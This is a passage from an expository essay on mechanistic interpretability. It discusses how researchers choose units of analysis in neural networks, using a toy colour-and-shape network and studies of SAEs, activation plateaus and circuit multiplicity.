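In the last row, the input has a colour but no shape, so $s = 0$. If a share $p$ of all inputs has only one attribute, the neuron axes need $(1-p) + 2p = 1 + p$ active entries on average, while colour and shape need $2(1-p) + p = 2 - p$. At $p = 0.2$ the averages are 1.2 and 1.8, and at $p = 0.8$ they are 1.8 and 1.2. The sparser choice flips at $p = ½$, although the network is exactly the same. (If the penalty is on total strength instead of the number of active entries, the flip comes at about 0.59, so even the form of the penalty matters.)

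Something similar happens in language models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them.

Splitting the weights doesn't help here. Suppose the next layer reports both attributes. Its matrix can be split by columns, which follow the neurons, or by rows, which follow colour and shape:

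$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

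A blue square needs one piece of the column split and both pieces of the row split. An input with only a colour needs both pieces of the column split and one piece of the row split. The averages are again $1 + p$ and $2 - p$.

The next layer's computation could favour one description. Suppose a neuron there computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$. Among whole objects, it responds only to blue squares, so whole objects are the natural units. If the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}((h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt2)$ instead, it responds equally to everything blue, so colour is the natural unit.

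Two interventions on a blue square can distinguish these networks. Changing its colour moves $h$ to (0, −1.41), which switches off either neuron. Changing its shape moves $h$ to (0, 1.41), which switches off only the neuron for blue squares. With the matrix that outputs both attributes, changing the colour affects only one output. This result favours colour and shape as the units, but only because the outputs are colour and shape.

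### What each test can rule out

Researchers used five other kinds of test in the seven cases. None of them on its own would settle the choice in the colour-and-shape network:

| Test | What it can rule out | Result for colour and shape |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | Scores that come from the inputs or the method, not from training | With almost any random weights, a dictionary can still use one entry per whole object |
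| New random seeds | Units that depend on where the method's training started | If every input has both attributes, each successful run finds the same four whole-object entries |
| Larger dictionaries | Claims that a dictionary is complete | Eight entries need only one active per input, fewer than either four-entry dictionary |
| Adversarial removal | Parts wrongly marked as unnecessary, including lookup tables | Both ways of splitting the matrix pass |
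| Unseen combinations | A separate, unrelated unit for each combination | Colour and shape predict the activation for red squares from the other three objects |

The prediction in the last row is the activation for a blue square plus that for a red circle, minus that for a blue circle: (1.41, 0) + (−1.41, 0) − (0, 1.41) = (0, −1.41). A dictionary of whole objects has no entry for an object that was missing from the data used to build it. The prediction's accuracy is good evidence about how the hidden layer is organised, but it does not show how later layers use that layer, since the prediction would be just as accurate if the next neuron responded only to blue squares.

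Untrained networks are the easiest control to run, and some methods have failed it. Flexible maps found the order of two names in untrained language models, and a language model could describe many latents from a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Passing this control shows that training made a difference, but not that the network uses the unit.

The tests for seeds and dictionary size can give conflicting results. When researchers allowed more subcomponents in the weight decomposition, the number in use hardly changed, but different seeds gave quite different subcomponents. Transcoders were more consistent between seeds, but their features kept splitting as the dictionary grew. The meaning of a disagreement between seeds also depends on what the researcher retrained. If two SAEs trained on the same network disagree, at least one of them isn't a unique description of it. Two separately trained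 networks may disagree because they learned different things, as the networks trained on card shuffles often did.

Adversarial removal is the only one of the five aimed directly at lookup tables, but its result depends on how hard the search is. The rest of the network can also react to a removal. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, but birds with permanent damage to it recover their song. The immediate effect partly reflects disruption to other circuits, so it doesn't isolate what the region does.

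### Pushing activations in different directions

Another way to look for a network's own units is to push its activations in various directions and measure how strongly later layers react. According to the theory of superposition, a network that computes with more features than it has dimensions has to suppress the interference between features without suppressing the features themselves. It should therefore react more to a push along one feature than to an equal push along a mixture of two.

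Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an activation in an early layer towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations have little effect, and researchers call this range an activation plateau. The plateau ends at the angle where that movement crosses a threshold.

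Suppose it ends at angle $\alpha_1$ for one direction and $\alpha_2$ for another. A mixing angle $\varphi$ sets the proportions of the two, from 0 degrees (only the first) to 90 degrees (only the second). The researchers fitted the angle $\alpha$ at which the plateau ends for each mixture with the formula

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

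If $p = 2$, the plateau's edge is an ellipse and neither direction is special. A response of this form can't single out more directions than the space has dimensions, which is too few for superposition. If $p$ is above 2, mixtures of the two directions need a larger $\sin\alpha$ to reach the edge than they would if $p$ were 2. When the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture needs $\sin\alpha$ to be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large, which is about 5% more for $p = 2.3$.

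$p$ was about 2.3 for directions based on human concepts, which the researchers built by averaging the differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". It was smaller but still above 2 for SAE latents and for directions found by searching for strong effects on later layers. It was about 2 for random directions and for those along which activations vary most. In an artificial model with known features, $p$ was above 2 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the tested direction away from them.

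The colour-and-shape network shows when this test can help. If the next layer only outputs the two attributes, equal pushes in any direction change its outputs equally, so $p = 2$ for either description. But if the next layer does not respond to changes in colour or shape below some threshold, an even mixture of colour and shape has to be 1.41 times as long as a push along colour alone to change the output. An even mixture of the two neurons can be shorter than a push along either neuron and still change it. The test would therefore favour colour and shape, which is reasonable because the next layer applies its threshold to each of them separately.

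The result held in all six language models and is evidence that some directions in them are special. But the effect is small, and three kinds of candidate direction passed, so the test doesn't pick out one complete set of units. It also doesn't show what the network uses a direction for.

The results of these experiments depend heavily on the comparison. Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier found that GPT-2 reacts more when its activation moves towards another real activation than when it moves towards a random one with similar statistics. Lee and Heimersheim (*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, 2024) point out that both moves also subtract the original activation, which has a large effect of its own. When they instead moved the activation along the difference between two other activations, real and random activations gave almost the same result.

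All the SAE latents that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than directions chosen uniformly at random. Compared with random directions that had the same statistics as real activations, the latents had more or less effect depending on the SAE. Latents from SAEs trained to preserve the network's output didn't have more effect than those from ordinary SAEs, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that these latents are spread more evenly over all directions, including many in which activations rarely vary.

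*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that moving an activation towards an artificial one built from latents affects GPT-2 more than moving it towards a random one. Artificial activations that preserved the relationships between latents behaved more like real ones, so treating latents as an unordered collection loses information about how they combine.

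Gradients may miss these effects altogether. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) notes that the model's output may vary so little around an activation's current value that the gradient there is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes to the activation.

### How many explanations fit one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of a single network can pass standard tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is so small that they could try every possible circuit.

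They ran each circuit with everything else removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off between "false" and "true". One neuron can often be read in several ways. For example, if a neuron's activation is the number of true inputs (0, 1 or 2), it computes OR with a cut-off of 0.5 and AND with a cut-off of 1.5. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

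The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They searched for groups of neurons whose activations perfectly matched an algorithm's variables when the researchers swapped values between inputs. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. They trained networks with different numbers of neurons per hidden layer on various logic gates, and these were the median counts:

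| Neurons per hidden layer | Starting from circuits | Starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers tested only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped being significant after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

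These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because many of the explanations may differ very little. Someone who described the neuron above as counting true inputs wouldn't have to choose between OR and AND. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit. Some use the same cut-off and differ only in whether one neuron computes OR or copies its first input. Those two readings disagree only about a pair of signals that never occurs in that circuit.

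Other differences are more serious, since the two algorithms for XOR have different intermediate steps. The tests were also fairly weak, because a circuit could pass by working on its own even if the full network didn't depend on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving any part out. They don't think preferring the sparsest circuit is enough, and ask whether a completely different explanation should be rejected because it has one extra node.

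Some evidence comes from language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that the problem persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

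Two circuits with different parts may still carry out the same computation, as in work by Bayat Makou and colleagues cited in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026). But the alternative circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* itself were not interchangeable, so at least some of the disagreement is about what the network does, not only about which parts to list.

### Which units suit which purpose

If several descriptions pass the same tests, a researcher can still choose between them by what they are for. Mueller and colleagues match units to three common aims:

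| Aim | Suggested units | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a behaviour without a prior hypothesis | Directions found without labels, such as SAE latents | Someone has to label them, and the search may need repeating after fine-tuning |
| Check a proposed mechanism | Subspaces found by learning a rotation | The researcher has to guess the mechanism first |
| Find where something happens | Neurons, groups of neurons or whole layers | They reveal little about how it happens |

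Changing a whole layer often has side effects. Changing a group of neurons is more precise, but a layer with 768 neurons has $2^{768}$ possible groups, too many to try them all. Labels that describe neurons and latents often cover inputs that don't activate the unit and miss inputs that do.

Convenience also affects the choice of unit. Mueller and colleagues point out that some software libraries make it easiest to study neurons, heads and layers, while others are built for subspaces. Most studies compare a new method only with methods that use the same kind of unit, which makes it hard to tell whether a better result comes from the unit or from the search.

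Which units look best can depend on what researchers measure. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent and specific, in addition to the usual criteria of necessity and sufficiency. Circuits of larger components were consistent but not specific, and circuits of MLP neurons were the reverse. Preliminary evidence suggests that circuits of learned features have neither property.

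There may also be better units that nobody has tried properly. Black, Sharkey and colleagues propose using regions of activation space as units. Each ReLU neuron is on at one side of a flat boundary and off at the other, and together these boundaries cut the space into many small regions called polytopes. Within a polytope, the rest of the network is a single matrix multiplication plus a constant, and neighbouring polytopes usually behave similarly. A feature could then be a group of neighbouring polytopes.

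Using polytopes as units helps with a problem that directions have. If a direction carries a meaning, scaling up an activation should change only how strongly the network represents that meaning. But when Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. The scaled activations had crossed into other polytopes.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" grouped similar activations from an image classifier and from GPT-2, and most of the groups had a single clear meaning. Grouping examples only by which neurons were on, which identifies the polytope each example falls in, could also bring together examples with similar meanings. However, many directions in the same networks also had clear meanings, so the experiment doesn't show that directions are the wrong unit. Polytopes are also much harder to work with, because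 their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Whether one set of units is correct

Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a neural network "at its joints". The phrase suggests that a network has natural divisions to find, though they add that work on causality hasn't yet produced a standard set of units. They also say it is unclear whether superposition is how networks work or just a useful idea.

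In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network has one explanation of its own. They reason that a network that succeeds on inputs it has never seen must contain structure that matches regularities in the world, because otherwise its success would be a miracle. Philosophers use the same argument to defend belief in electrons, since theories that include electrons make so many correct predictions.

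Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the argument to researchers' explanations. If an explanation predicts the activations in every layer and the representations pass intervention tests, it is probably close to the network's own explanation.

This is a good reason to think that networks contain structure worth finding, but a weaker reason to think that only one description fits. In the colour-and-shape network, both dictionaries predict every activation exactly. Calling them the same explanation in two notations means giving up the claim that one set of units is correct. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics start from different basic quantities and make the same predictions.

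The best argument for a correct set seems to me to come from interventions, though the claim it supports is narrower.

Whether a neuron responds to everything blue or only to blue squares is a fact about the network and doesn't depend on what a researcher wants to know. Two descriptions can match on ordinary inputs but imply different results after an edit, so an experiment can show that one of them is wrong. The direction in GPT-2's MLP failed such a test because replacing the whole MLP didn't change the answer.

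The opposing view is that the right units depend on the question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of this. They think the best explanation depends partly on which concepts a person already has and what they want to do. A safety guarantee, for example, requires a more precise explanation than rough steering does. Methods also bring assumptions, since training an SAE assumes that features are sparse and linear. Some assumption is unavoidable, because almost any algorithm can match a network if the maps between them are unrestricted.

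Two people can understand the colour-and-shape network correctly and still choose different units because they have different goals. Flagging everything red requires a unit for colour, but units for whole objects may be better for explaining why the network makes mistakes on blue squares.

These views are compatible up to a point. The question we ask determines which interventions matter, but their effects are facts about the network. But a question can still have more than one answer. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour to explain and the standard of success, and still found thousands of explanations. Researchers disagree about whether stricter tests would leave only one.

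Hu and colleagues suggest treating the unit as a hypothesis and looking for what stays the same across conditions. In their example from the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task variables from a population of neurons after excluding the neurons that responded selectively to those variables. A study of single neurons could easily have missed this. In SAEs, a subspace may stay the same even when the individual latents vary.

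However, a unit that is stable across seeds may not match what later layers respond to. If every input to the colour-and-shape network has both a colour and a shape, each successful dictionary finds the four whole objects, even when the next neuron responds only to colour. A stable unit therefore still has to pass an intervention test on the layers that use it.
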